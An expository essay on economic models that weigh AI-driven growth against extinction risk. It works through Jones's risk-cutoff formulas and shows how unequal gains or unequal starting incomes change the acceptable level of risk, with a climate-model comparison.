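# Equal and unequal gains from AI: how distribution changes the risk a society should accept

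## How growth models turn benefits and dangers into an acceptable level of risk

Economists have begun to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a gamble that could bring much faster economic growth or cause human extinction. Software that can do the work of scientists and engineers might raise living standards by 10 percent a year or more, compared with the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged for the past 150 years. Extinction could occur because someone uses AI to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, or because an AI system more capable than people pursues goals incompatible with human survival. A small body of research measures the benefits of growth and the harm of extinction on a common scale to calculate the risk cutoff, which is the highest probability of human extinction at which a decision-maker would still choose to go ahead with AI.

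This research usually describes humanity as a representative agent, a single imagined person who receives the average outcome. In practice, some people usually gain far more than the average from technology, some gain nothing and some lose, while extinction would kill everyone. Whether the level of risk acceptable to this average person also suits an unequal population depends on how that level is calculated.

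### Consumption, utility and the value of a year of life

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built the simplest of these models. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He had set out the argument a year earlier in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). The model starts from consumption, written c, which is what a person spends on goods and services in a year. A utility function turns that amount into a number for how good a year of life is:

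u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The curvature parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar adds half as much to the richer person's well-being when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. At exactly γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithmic form u(c) = ū + log c instead. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich the person already is, so well-being rises slowly but without limit.

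When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. The term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is then negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so the value of a year of life approaches ū but never exceeds it, however much people consume. Jones (2025) illustrated this in slides for a November 2025 talk, saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, and that people with high living standards instead need more years in which to enjoy them.

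The constant ū also sets living against dying. Jones scored death at zero, which means that life has to score above zero if anyone is to prefer it, and with γ above 1 the formula without ū would put every level of consumption below death. To find a value for the constant he turned to the value of a statistical life, the sum implied by what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they have paid $10 million between them and can expect to save one life. US agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules. Jones spread it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, and divided by average US consumption, which he put at about $40,000. A year of life comes out at about six years' worth of consumption. Jones called this multiple v(c), and in terms of the utility function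 it equals

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the well-being that one more dollar brings. Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption.

Jones measured consumption in units of today's US average, so that c = 1, and chose ū to make v(1) equal 6. That requires ū = 6 under logarithmic utility, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. With γ = 2, a year of life at today's average US consumption has a utility of 6 out of a maximum of 7, so faster growth can add at most 1. With γ = 3, the maximum is 6.5, so faster growth can add at most 0.5.

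The value of a year of life rises with consumption. It rises very slowly under logarithmic utility, linearly when γ = 2, and roughly with the square of consumption when γ = 3. This is why Jones expected rich and poor people to judge the same gamble differently.

### Ten percent growth at one percent risk

Suppose a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the sum of everyone's expected well-being, can switch on an AI system that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs. Each year of running also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The planner picks the number of years, T. To keep the problem simple, Jones made all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever and growth stops. Expected welfare is

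e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the annual risk, g the growth rate, N the number of people, c₀ consumption today and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Running the system for one more year puts lives worth v(c) years of consumption at a risk of δ, and in return consumption rises by the fraction g. The planner should carry on until the two balance:

v(c) = g/δ

With 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, the ratio on the right is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, so the planner runs the system until consumption is high enough to raise that value to 10. Under logarithmic utility, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so consumption must multiply by about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth a year. Over those 40 years, a 1 percent annual risk leaves a 67 percent chance of survival, so the planner accepts about a 1-in-3 chance of human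 extinction.

With γ = 2, the same rule stops the system after four and a half years. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent, and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the system runs for 2.4 years and the risk is about 2 percent. These cases assume the same technology and differ only in how quickly extra consumption loses value as the imagined person gets richer.

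The answer is just as sensitive to the level of danger. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, below the starting value of 6, and the planner never switches the system on at any of these curvatures. Jones called his two risk figures "completely made up" and said that any sensible range of uncertainty includes both. Under logarithmic utility, the optimal period of AI use can therefore be anywhere from zero to 40 years, and the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for giving advice.

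*The AI Dilemma* makes a simplification that favours AI: the economy does not grow unless the planner runs the AI system. A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, let consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spread the risk over time. The optimal time to run the system then fell from 37 years to 15 in one calibration, and it fell to zero in another. In most of the other cases the change was modest, because 2 percent growth is a poor substitute for the much faster growth with AI.

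### The risk cutoff

The planner chooses a one-in-three risk when free to stop at any point, but would accept a higher risk if the only choice were to take or refuse the whole 55-fold rise in consumption. Under logarithmic utility, that rise would increase the value of a year of life from 6 to 10. A 60 percent chance of 10 is exactly as good as a certain 6, so the planner would accept any risk below 40 percent.

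The general rule has the same form. Let U₀ be welfare without AI and U₁ welfare with AI if all goes well. Since death scores zero, a gamble with extinction probability δ is worth (1−δ) × U₁. Going ahead makes sense when (1−δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, and the risk cutoff is the probability at which the two are equal:

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

The cutoff for acceptable risk is the share of welfare in the good outcome that would not exist without AI. If AI contributes a twentieth of that welfare, the gain justifies at most a 5 percent risk of losing all of it.

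Jones applied this formula to a fuller model in which consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent a year with it. Extinction is a one-time risk at the moment of adoption. People die of ordinary causes at a rate of 1 percent a year. The planner adds a further 1 percent for impatience, net of births, and so discounts the future at 2 percent a year.

For γ = 2 the arithmetic fits on an envelope. A person who enjoyed the maximum of 7 every year would, at that discount rate, have a total of 350. Ordinary growth of 2 percent already provides 325 of it, and growth of 10 percent provides 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. An economic singularity, meaning infinite consumption from the first day, would provide the full 350 and raise the cutoff only to 7.1 percent. There were 25 points left to win, and 10 percent growth had already won two-thirds of them. Jones's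 results for all three curvatures, with mortality unchanged, are these:

| Curvature (γ) | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At a curvature of 1 or less, the right-hand column would read 100 percent, because any chance of survival multiplied by infinite well-being beats the world as it is. Jones found this unappealing and took it as a reason to prefer values above 1, in line with a large economic literature. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which he cited in later work, the median respondent put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. A planner with γ = 2 would turn down 10 percent growth at either level of risk, though only narrowly at 5 percent, while one with near-logarithmic utility would readily accept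 it.

The cutoffs also depend on the discount rate and the value of life. When Jones lowered the discount rate, giving later generations more weight, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. It goes to zero as discounting disappears, because the planner would then be risking an endless future for a finite gain. In 2025 Jones used $56,000 for average US consumption, up from $40,000 in the earlier paper. With the newer figure, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, and the cutoff for 10 percent growth and γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to about 6 percent. All the cutoffs change a great deal if AI also lengthens lives.

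The size of the population has no such effect. The number N multiplies both U₀ and U₁, so it drops out of the ratio, and the cutoff is the same for a hundred people as for eight billion. Everyone gains from the growth and everyone dies if the gamble fails, so adding people raises the total gain and the total loss in the same proportion. The discount rate cancels in the simple model for the same reason, but it stays in the fuller model because growth takes time to arrive.

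Jones represents everybody by an average person, writing total welfare as N × u(c) with the same consumption, c, for each of N people. If consumption differed between people, total welfare would be the sum u(c₁) + u(c₂) and so on. N would still cancel, but the distribution of consumption would affect the result, because the average of people's utilities generally differs from the utility of their average consumption. The deaths would be worldwide, but the value of 6 comes from American safety policy and spending, so the person in the model is not an average human being.

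A planner who adds up individuals in this way also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, because each individual faces a 10 percent chance of death in both cases. Jones acknowledged that many people don't see the two as equivalent, and that their view could lead to more cautious cutoffs.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

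A cutoff presumes that the choice is yes or no. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed instead that development will go ahead and worked out how much of national income should go towards making it safer. This time he named the representative agent outright. The agent has an income, spends an amount x on reducing the risk and consumes what is left, so as to maximise

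u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after the spending, V is the well-being still to come if the agent survives, and β discounts it. More spending means less consumption now and a better chance of keeping V. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1−s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones calculated the value of remaining life by dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000, to get about 180 years of consumption. Even with a very low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the product of the three is 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). As a benchmark, he used the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of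 about 0.3 percent.

The full calculation produces a larger number. In the baseline, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Unlimited money could remove half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Curvature is 2, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the agent should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones reported the same baseline in a January 2025 draft. The recommended spending falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is halved, or to 5.9 percent if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if the calculation counts one future generation as large as the present one.

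Because nobody knows these inputs, Jones also drew them at random ten million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. In the summary of his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justifiable in most of the scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put that minimum at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and declined to name an exact optimum, saying only that it is far above current spending. A minimum is a sounder reading of the model than an exact optimum, because the baseline result of 15.8 percent varies so much when a single input changes.

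Population size has to be handled differently here because the risk depends on total spending, which is the population N times spending per person x. A larger population would therefore make safety cheaper for each person. Jones removed this effect by setting N to 1 and defining the effectiveness of spending by what a full year of GDP would achieve. The agent is again an average American, about 40 years old, with one income and one value of life.

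In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agreed that society should invest significantly more, but she pointed out that Jones's estimate assumes the cost of losing all human life equals the sum of the costs of losing each life separately. She tested this assumption against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life over a ten-year horizon, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's method. She suggested that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may be poor at judging very small probabilities. If the second explanation is right, Jones's estimate of how much to spend could still be correct, even though governments spend far less.

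### Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoff

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compared welfare with and without AI across a wider set of dangers. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In their model, explosive growth requires people to hand over the most important decisions to AI. The AI may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing, in which case everyone dies immediately. It may also start out well and go wrong decades later. If neither happens, the economy grows by up to 40 percent a year, against 1.75 percent without the handover.

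For immediate extinction, the rule is the same as Jones's cutoff formula, written in different notation. With the baseline assumptions of 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and a utility curvature (γ) of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of no more than 0.28 percent. With everything else unchanged, the cutoff is 45 percent under logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and about 0.001 percent, or 1 in 87,000, with γ = 2. With γ = 0.7, the lowest value tested, the planner would go ahead at any risk short of certainty, because welfare with a well-behaved AI is then infinite.

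Delaying extinction makes it only slightly easier to accept. At the baseline settings, the planner would agree to certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the handover. If the danger instead grew in step with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never agree. Growiec and Prettner also calculated that even with logarithmic utility, which makes the planner more willing to take risks, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

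At γ = 2, Jones finds a cutoff of 4.9 percent. Growiec and Prettner find one of 0.001 percent, even though they assume faster growth, which should raise the cutoff. The difference comes from the constant ū, which Jones chose to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead used u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which sets the value of life to zero at bare subsistence, so its value today depends on how far consumption has risen above that level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million.

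Replacing the value of life in Growiec and Prettner's baseline with Jones's value of six, and changing nothing else, raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Steeper curvature does lower the acceptable risk in both models, as Growiec and Prettner argue. But their finding that a realistic planner would accept almost no risk depends much more on their value of life, which is far above any used in US safety policy.

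They came closer than Jones to putting distribution into the model. Their paper sets out several social welfare functions, which are rules for combining everyone's well-being into one ranking of outcomes. One adds up well-being across people, another averages it, and another counts only the well-being of the worst-off person. A general formula covers all of them and includes a parameter for inequality aversion, but they set that parameter aside in their calculations. There, utility depends on humanity's total consumption, regardless of who receives it, and population enters only through its growth rate, which they fold into the discount rate. They add in a footnote that if the true welfare function includes inequality aversion, their analysis understates the consequences of misalignment.

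### Why economists start with one average person

The main reason for modeling one person instead of many households is that the inputs are so uncertain. When the annual risk might as easily be 2 percent as 1, modeling households in detail would add precision without reducing the main uncertainty. Jones said he wanted to see how the answer changes with the setup of the problem, and was not after an exact answer. With one person in the model, a reader can also trace the difference between 35 percent and 4.9 percent to a single parameter and check it by hand. The weakness in Growiec and Prettner's calibration is visible for the same reason.

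Agencies publish one value of a statistical life and apply it to the whole population, and economists know little about how to combine the attitudes of people who differ in how much risk they will accept. Growiec and Prettner called this "uncharted territory" and warned that the few people who actually decide may tolerate far more risk than most. Many economists would add that the size of a gain and its division are separate problems, and that taxes and transfers can deal with the division afterwards.

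One average person is a fairly natural way to represent the loss, since extinction would affect everyone, but the gains are harder to represent that way. In these models, growth of 10 percent means that every person's consumption rises by 10 percent a year, and the 4.9 percent cutoff applies to someone who can count on that increase.

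## What changes when the gains are unequal

An economy can grow by 10 percent a year while most people's consumption stays flat, if a few people's consumption rises fast enough. The average is the same as if everyone had gained 10 percent. We can use the same utility function as before to calculate how much the risk cutoff depends on who receives the gains, but we first need to define "equal gains", which can mean several things.

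### The same sum, the same percentage or the same improvement

Equal gains could mean that everyone receives the same sum of money, the same percentage rise in consumption, or the same improvement in well-being. Suppose Ann consumes $20,000 a year and Ben consumes $80,000. Jones measures consumption, c, in units of $40,000, so Ann consumes 0.5 units and Ben consumes 2. With a curvature of γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so a year of life has a utility of 5 for Ann and 6.5 for Ben.

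If each of them receives an extra $20,000, Ann's consumption doubles and her score rises by 1. Ben's consumption rises by a quarter and his score rises by 0.1, a tenth of Ann's gain.

If both double their consumption instead, Ann again gains $20,000 and a full point, while Ben gains $80,000 but only a quarter of a point.

Equal improvements require very different sums. Ann would need only about $2,900 more a year to gain the quarter of a point that $80,000 brings Ben. No sum could give Ben the full point that Ann gets from $20,000, because he is already within half a point of the ceiling of 7. Under logarithmic utility, the same percentage gain always brings the same improvement, so those two meanings of an equal gain coincide, but the same sum still does more for Ann.

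In a representative-agent model, it does not matter whether "equal gains" means the same sum, the same percentage or the same improvement, because people who start at the same level and receive the same sum also receive the other two. The example below therefore starts everyone at the same level and varies only who gains.

### One winner in ten

Suppose everyone consumes 1 today and will continue to without AI. AI either kills everyone at once, which has a utility of zero, or raises consumption immediately and permanently. Jones did not publish this one-shot case, but his utility function and cutoff formula are enough to work it out.

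Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer. With γ = 2, the score of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.9, and the cutoff is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13.0 percent. With logarithmic utility, the score rises to 8.3 and the cutoff is 27.7 percent. The 13.0 percent cutoff is well above the 4.9 percent that Jones found for 10 percent growth, mainly because this example assumes no growth without AI. In his fuller model, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually have made people rich anyway.

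Suppose instead that consumption rises to 91 for one person in ten and stays at 1 for the other nine. Average consumption is still 10. With γ = 2, the winner's score rises to 6.99, but the average score of all ten people rises to only 6.099. The cutoff is 1 − 6/6.099, or 1.6 percent. With logarithmic utility, it is 7.0 percent.

A planner who looked only at average consumption would still calculate a maximum acceptable risk of 13.0 or 27.7 percent, depending on the utility function. The median answers in the survey of AI researchers were 5 and 10 percent. When everyone gains, a planner with either utility function would accept both risks. When one person in ten gains, a planner with γ = 2 would reject both, and one with logarithmic utility would accept 5 percent but not 10.

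The ten people would not agree among themselves. With γ = 2, the winner would personally accept a risk of up to about 14 percent, and with logarithmic utility up to 43 percent. The other nine would accept none, because they would be risking their lives for no gain. The planner's 1.6 percent is an average of these ten individual cutoffs, weighted by how well off each person would be if AI succeeded. Nobody in the population actually holds that view of the gamble. (Some people might even end up poorer than they started, which would pull the planner's cutoff down further.)

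The size of the drop barely depends on the value of life. With Jones's later figure of 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, the cutoffs become 16.7 percent when everyone gains and 2.2 percent when one person in ten gains. Both are higher than before, but the first is still about eight times the second.

### Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent

In *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), the British economist Anthony Atkinson devised a way to express an unequal outcome as a single level of consumption. He treated measuring inequality as mathematically the same problem as measuring risk. A risk-averse person would swap an uncertain income for a smaller certain one. Similarly, a society that values extra income less the richer its recipient would swap an unequal distribution for an equal one with a lower average. The single level, called the equally distributed equivalent, is the consumption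 that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it.

With the utility function used here, the formula is

c_e = [average of c^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

When γ is 2, this means taking the average of 1/c and then inverting it. In the one-in-ten example, 1/c is 1 for each of the nine and 1/91 for the winner. The average is 0.901, and its inverse is 1.11. So a tenfold rise in average consumption that goes entirely to one person in ten is worth the same as an 11 percent rise for everyone.

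Atkinson's measure of inequality is the gap between this figure and the average, as a share of the average. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* describes it as how much society would be willing to give up to eliminate inequality. Here the average is 10 and the equivalent is 1.11, so society would be willing to give up 89 percent of its consumption to have the rest divided equally.

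The equivalent also corrects the representative-agent model. If the single imagined person receives 1.11 instead of 10, the usual formula gives a cutoff of 1.6 percent, the same as the sum over ten people. A modeller can still use one person, but has to know the distribution to work out what that person should receive. Because inequality and risk have the same mathematics, 1.6 percent is also the cutoff for somebody with a one-in-ten chance of being the winner.

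Inequality reduces the value of a gain more when utility is more curved. The one-in-ten outcome is worth an equal gain of 57 percent under logarithmic utility, 11 percent when γ is 2 and about 5 percent when γ is 3. Atkinson found a similar sensitivity in real data, where the ranking of countries by inequality changed a good deal with the parameter he chose. He also showed that the parameter doesn't affect the ranking of two distributions if they have the same average and their Lorenz curves do not cross. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent and so on. When these conditions hold, everyone who thinks a transfer from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement will rank the distributions the same way. The equal outcome (ten people at 10) and the unequal one (one at 91 and nine at 1) meet both conditions, so the unequal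 outcome is worse whatever the curvature, which affects only how much worse it is.

In Atkinson's measure, the parameter represents a society's aversion to inequality, which can exceed the curvature of individual utility. The calculations here use only that curvature, so they give no special priority to the worse off. The planner adds up well-being, and the cutoff falls because most of the money does little to increase a rich winner's well-being.

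### Why the number of winners matters more than their wealth

The same total gain can go to more or fewer people. In every row of this table average consumption rises from 1 to 10, and everyone who does not gain stays at 1.

| Who gains | Consumption of each winner | Cutoff, logarithmic utility | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Equal gain worth as much, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 900% |
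| One in two | 19 | 19.7% | 7.3% | 90% |
| One in five | 46 | 11.3% | 3.2% | 24% |
| One in ten | 91 | 7.0% | 1.6% | 11% |
| One in a hundred | 901 | 1.1% | 0.17% | 1% |

With γ = 2, a person whose consumption starts at 1 can gain at most one point of well-being, and someone whose consumption rises to 91 has already gained 0.99 of it. Infinite consumption would add only the remaining 0.01 and raise the planner's cutoff from 1.62 to 1.64 percent. If two people in ten gained instead of one, with the total gain unchanged, the cutoff would rise to 3.2 percent. Once winners are rich, the cutoff is roughly a sixth of the share of people who gain, however much each of them receives.

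An 11 percent rise in everyone's consumption is therefore worth about as much as unlimited wealth for one person in ten. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, a planner would accept a risk of up to 7.7 percent, more than four times the risk the planner would accept for making a tenth of humanity infinitely rich.

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain to a few people can in principle make up for their small number. But if only one person in ten gains, each winner's consumption would have to multiply by an absurd ten billion to bring the cutoff back to 27.7 percent. Someone who now consumes $40,000 a year would have to consume $400 trillion a year.

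The size of the gains still matters when they are small. With γ = 2, half of the possible improvement comes from the first doubling of consumption, and a person whose consumption rises by 20 percent benefits nearly twice as much as one whose consumption rises by 10 percent. Concentrating the gains therefore has a weaker effect when AI's effects are modest. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares two such futures for the United States. In both, AI raises annual productivity growth in the business sector by half a percentage point, which makes gross domestic product about 16 percent larger after three decades. In one future, the extra income goes to everybody in proportion to what they would have earned anyway, while in the other it all goes to the richest fifth.

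Dynan and colleagues studied the federal budget and did not consider extinction, but their figures can be used in the one-shot formula. If everyone started at 1, a 16 percent rise for all would justify a risk of 2.2 percent. An 80 percent rise for one person in five, which has the same average, would justify 1.5 percent. That is a much smaller drop than the one from 13.0 to 1.6 percent. The calculation understates the difference between the two futures, because the richest fifth of Americans start well above 1 and would benefit less from each extra dollar. Dynan and colleagues also mentioned, but did not model, the possibility that AI might raise productivity most for people outside the top fifth, which would reduce inequality.

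### When the average is still a good guide

If everyone's consumption rises by the same percentage, average consumption and the equally distributed equivalent grow at the same rate, even in a very unequal society, because proportional increases leave Atkinson's index unchanged. Average growth of 10 percent then describes the gain correctly, although the average still misstates people's starting level of well-being.

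Lower prices can also bring gains to people whose incomes do not rise. If prices halve and a person's income stays the same, their consumption doubles. Suppose this happens to the nine who gained nothing before, and the winner rises to 82 instead of 91 to keep the average at 10. With γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 1.6 to 8.4 percent. Moving only a tenth of the total gain to the nine closes more than half of the distance to 13.0 percent. A planner can therefore accept a substantial risk even when gains are far from equal, as long as nearly everybody gets a sizeable improvement.

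It is uncertain whether that will happen. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) expects the owners of AI capital, highly skilled workers, large technology firms and early adopters to gain first. He expects competition and falling costs to then spread the benefits to much more of the population, as he believes they did after earlier waves of innovation, and he compares this process to "trickle-down". He relies on argument and historical analogy, and does not estimate how large the later gains would be or when they would come.

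Timing also affects the cutoff. If the nine have to wait 20 years for their consumption to double, and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year as in Jones's fuller model, the cutoff falls from 8.4 percent to 6.3 percent. Slow diffusion is still far better than none, but the people waiting bear the whole risk from the first day.

Insurance could also make the average accurate. If all ten people agreed beforehand to pool whatever AI brought them, each would end up with 10 and the cutoff would return to 13.0 percent. The effect would be similar if everyone owned a share of every AI company, since people who missed out as workers would gain as investors. Taxes and transfers could do the same afterwards.

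In practice most people cannot buy such a share. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that can trade shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in companies that do not exist yet. In the main numerical example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent, but the typical household keeps only half of its former share, so its consumption falls by 25 percent. Listed AI shares pay out most when this happens, so households want them as partial protection. When the annual chance of such a leap is 1 percent, this demand raises their price relative to dividends to about double that of other shares. Full access to the private shares would remove most of this premium, because households could insure themselves directly.

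Andrew Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything in the paper except the preface. One of its propositions is that a household without insurance may rationally block AI development that would benefit society as a whole. Chen warns in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written and holds only in a version of the model without extinction risk. It therefore doesn't bear on the risk cutoff, but it suggests a separate reason for opposing AI. Someone who is sure AI will not kill anyone may still reject it for fear of ending up worse off, even when the average gain is large.

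### How inequality changed a climate model

Climate economists had met the same difficulty with averages a decade earlier. William Nordhaus's RICE model (Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming to calculate the best carbon price. It divides the world into 12 regions and assumes that everyone in a region consumes the regional average. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) used World Bank data to split each region into five equal-sized income groups. Counting the inequality within regions raised the global Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything, from 0.55 to 0.65.

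They kept nearly all of Nordhaus's other assumptions, including a curvature of 2, so that any change in the answer would come from the description of inequality. Then they varied who suffers the damage. Their example has two equally large groups, whose members earn $4,000 and $40,000 a year, and damage of 5 percent of their combined income, or $2,200. The last column of the table, calculated here from their figures, gives the total loss of well-being relative to the first row, with γ = 2.

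| How damage falls | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | Relative loss of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 |
| Equally | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 6.6 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 17 |

When damage was proportional to income, the best carbon price in the full model was almost the same as with no inequality within regions. It rose significantly when each income group bore an equal share of the damage, and rose further when damage was inversely proportional to income. That last price was close to the one RICE produces under the assumptions of the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government. The review had reached much more urgent conclusions than Nordhaus, largely because it gave far more weight to future generations, a choice economists had debated for years. Dennig and colleagues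 concluded that the distribution of damage may matter as much as the weight given to future generations.

Adding inequality to the climate model changed the result very little by itself. The result changed when damage was no longer proportional to income, just as the cutoff for AI changes when gains are no longer proportional to income. Both cases use the same utility function. With γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit but no lower one, so gains that go to a few people add little to total well-being, while the harm from losses to the poor can grow without limit. The climate result depends on those losses to the poor, so it is not direct evidence about the size of the effect for AI, where the gains are unequal but extinction would take everything from everyone.

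The averages also hid people who became poorer while their region grew richer. If damage is inversely proportional to income, the poorest fifth of Africans see no growth even under the carbon price that looked best in the model without inequality. Marc Fleurbaey, a co-author, said in Princeton University's *More aggressive climate policies are needed to save the future poor* (2015), "We need to stop thinking that future generations will be uniformly rich."

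It is uncertain how climate damage will be divided between rich and poor people. Dennig and colleagues found few estimates, which mostly suggested that poor people lose a larger share of their income than rich people. A study of tropical storms found a pattern between everyone losing the same amount and everyone losing the same share of income. Dennig and colleagues also assumed that people bear the cost of cutting emissions in proportion to their income. If poor people paid a larger share of their income than rich people, through energy bills for instance, the best carbon price would be lower.

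Economists often reply to such findings that governments can redistribute income separately. Dennig and colleagues tested how much redistribution it would take to make the simpler model's carbon price correct when everyone in a region suffers equal damage. They added a flat tax on consumption, paid the revenue back in equal amounts to everyone in the region, and assumed that the tax would not discourage anyone from working. The necessary rate was 65 percent in every region and every period. They then tried aid from the four richest regions to the other eight, divided equally among the recipients, and found that no amount would be enough.

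## Unequal starting points: would the poor or the rich accept more risk?

The ten people in the earlier example all started with the same consumption, unlike people in any real population. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones briefly argued that people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards because extra consumption benefits them so much. He argued that rich people and very risk-averse people would be much less willing.

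The argument depends on v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of a person's own consumption. For a small gain, the highest risk worth taking is roughly the percentage rise in consumption divided by v(c). For a 1 percent rise, someone who values a year of life at ten years of consumption would accept a risk of about 0.1 percent, and someone who values it at two years would accept about 0.5 percent.

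When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption, so the dollar value of a year of life rises faster than consumption. For example, one person might consume $8,000 a year and another $72,000, or 0.2 and 1.8 times the US average of $40,000 that Jones used. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 0.4 years of consumption ($3,200) to the poorer person and 11.6 years (about $835,000) to the richer one. Under logarithmic utility the figures are much closer, at 4.4 years ($35,000) for the poorer person and 6.6 years ($474,000) for the richer one.

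### A poor half and a rich half

Suppose half the population starts at 0.2 and the other half at 1.8, so that average consumption is 1, as before. AI either kills everyone at once or makes everybody ten times richer, and the same formula gives these cutoffs:

| Whose cutoff | γ = 2 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| A person who starts at 0.2 | 69% | 34% |
| A person who starts at 1.8 | 7% | 26% |
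| The planner, adding up everyone | 37% | 29.6% |
| The average person, who starts at 1 | 13% | 27.7% |

With γ = 2, the score of a year of life rises from 2 to 6.5 for the poorer person and from 6.44 to 6.94 for the richer one. The poor half gets nine-tenths of the extra well-being from only a tenth of the extra money. An average person who starts at 1 is already close to the ceiling of 7 and has little to gain, so a model of only that person misses most of the benefit. Under logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise adds 2.3 points to anybody's score, and the planner's cutoff barely moves.

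Ignoring unequal starting points therefore makes these models understate how much risk a planner would accept, while ignoring unequal gains makes them overstate it. The two errors do not generally cancel, because the result depends on who gains. If only the rich half became ten times richer, average consumption would rise from 1 to 9.1. With γ = 2, the average person would accept a 12.9 percent risk for that gain, but the planner would accept only 5.6 percent. If only the poor half became ten times richer, average consumption would rise to 1.9. The average person would then accept a 7.3 percent risk, and the planner 35 percent. A model of the average person would therefore rank these two futures in the opposite order from the planner.

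The planner's 37 percent also hides a sharp disagreement. It is about five times the risk that the rich half would accept, and little more than half of what the poor half would. (Age and health would divide people too, since the old and the sick have the most to gain from longer lives.)

### Lives that score below death

The 69 percent cutoff looks less convincing when the formula is applied to even poorer people. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero, the value the formula gives to death, at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Anyone below that line would count as better off dead and would accept any gamble that offered a chance of a life above it. Someone on $6,000 a year, just above the line, would accept a 95 percent risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption.

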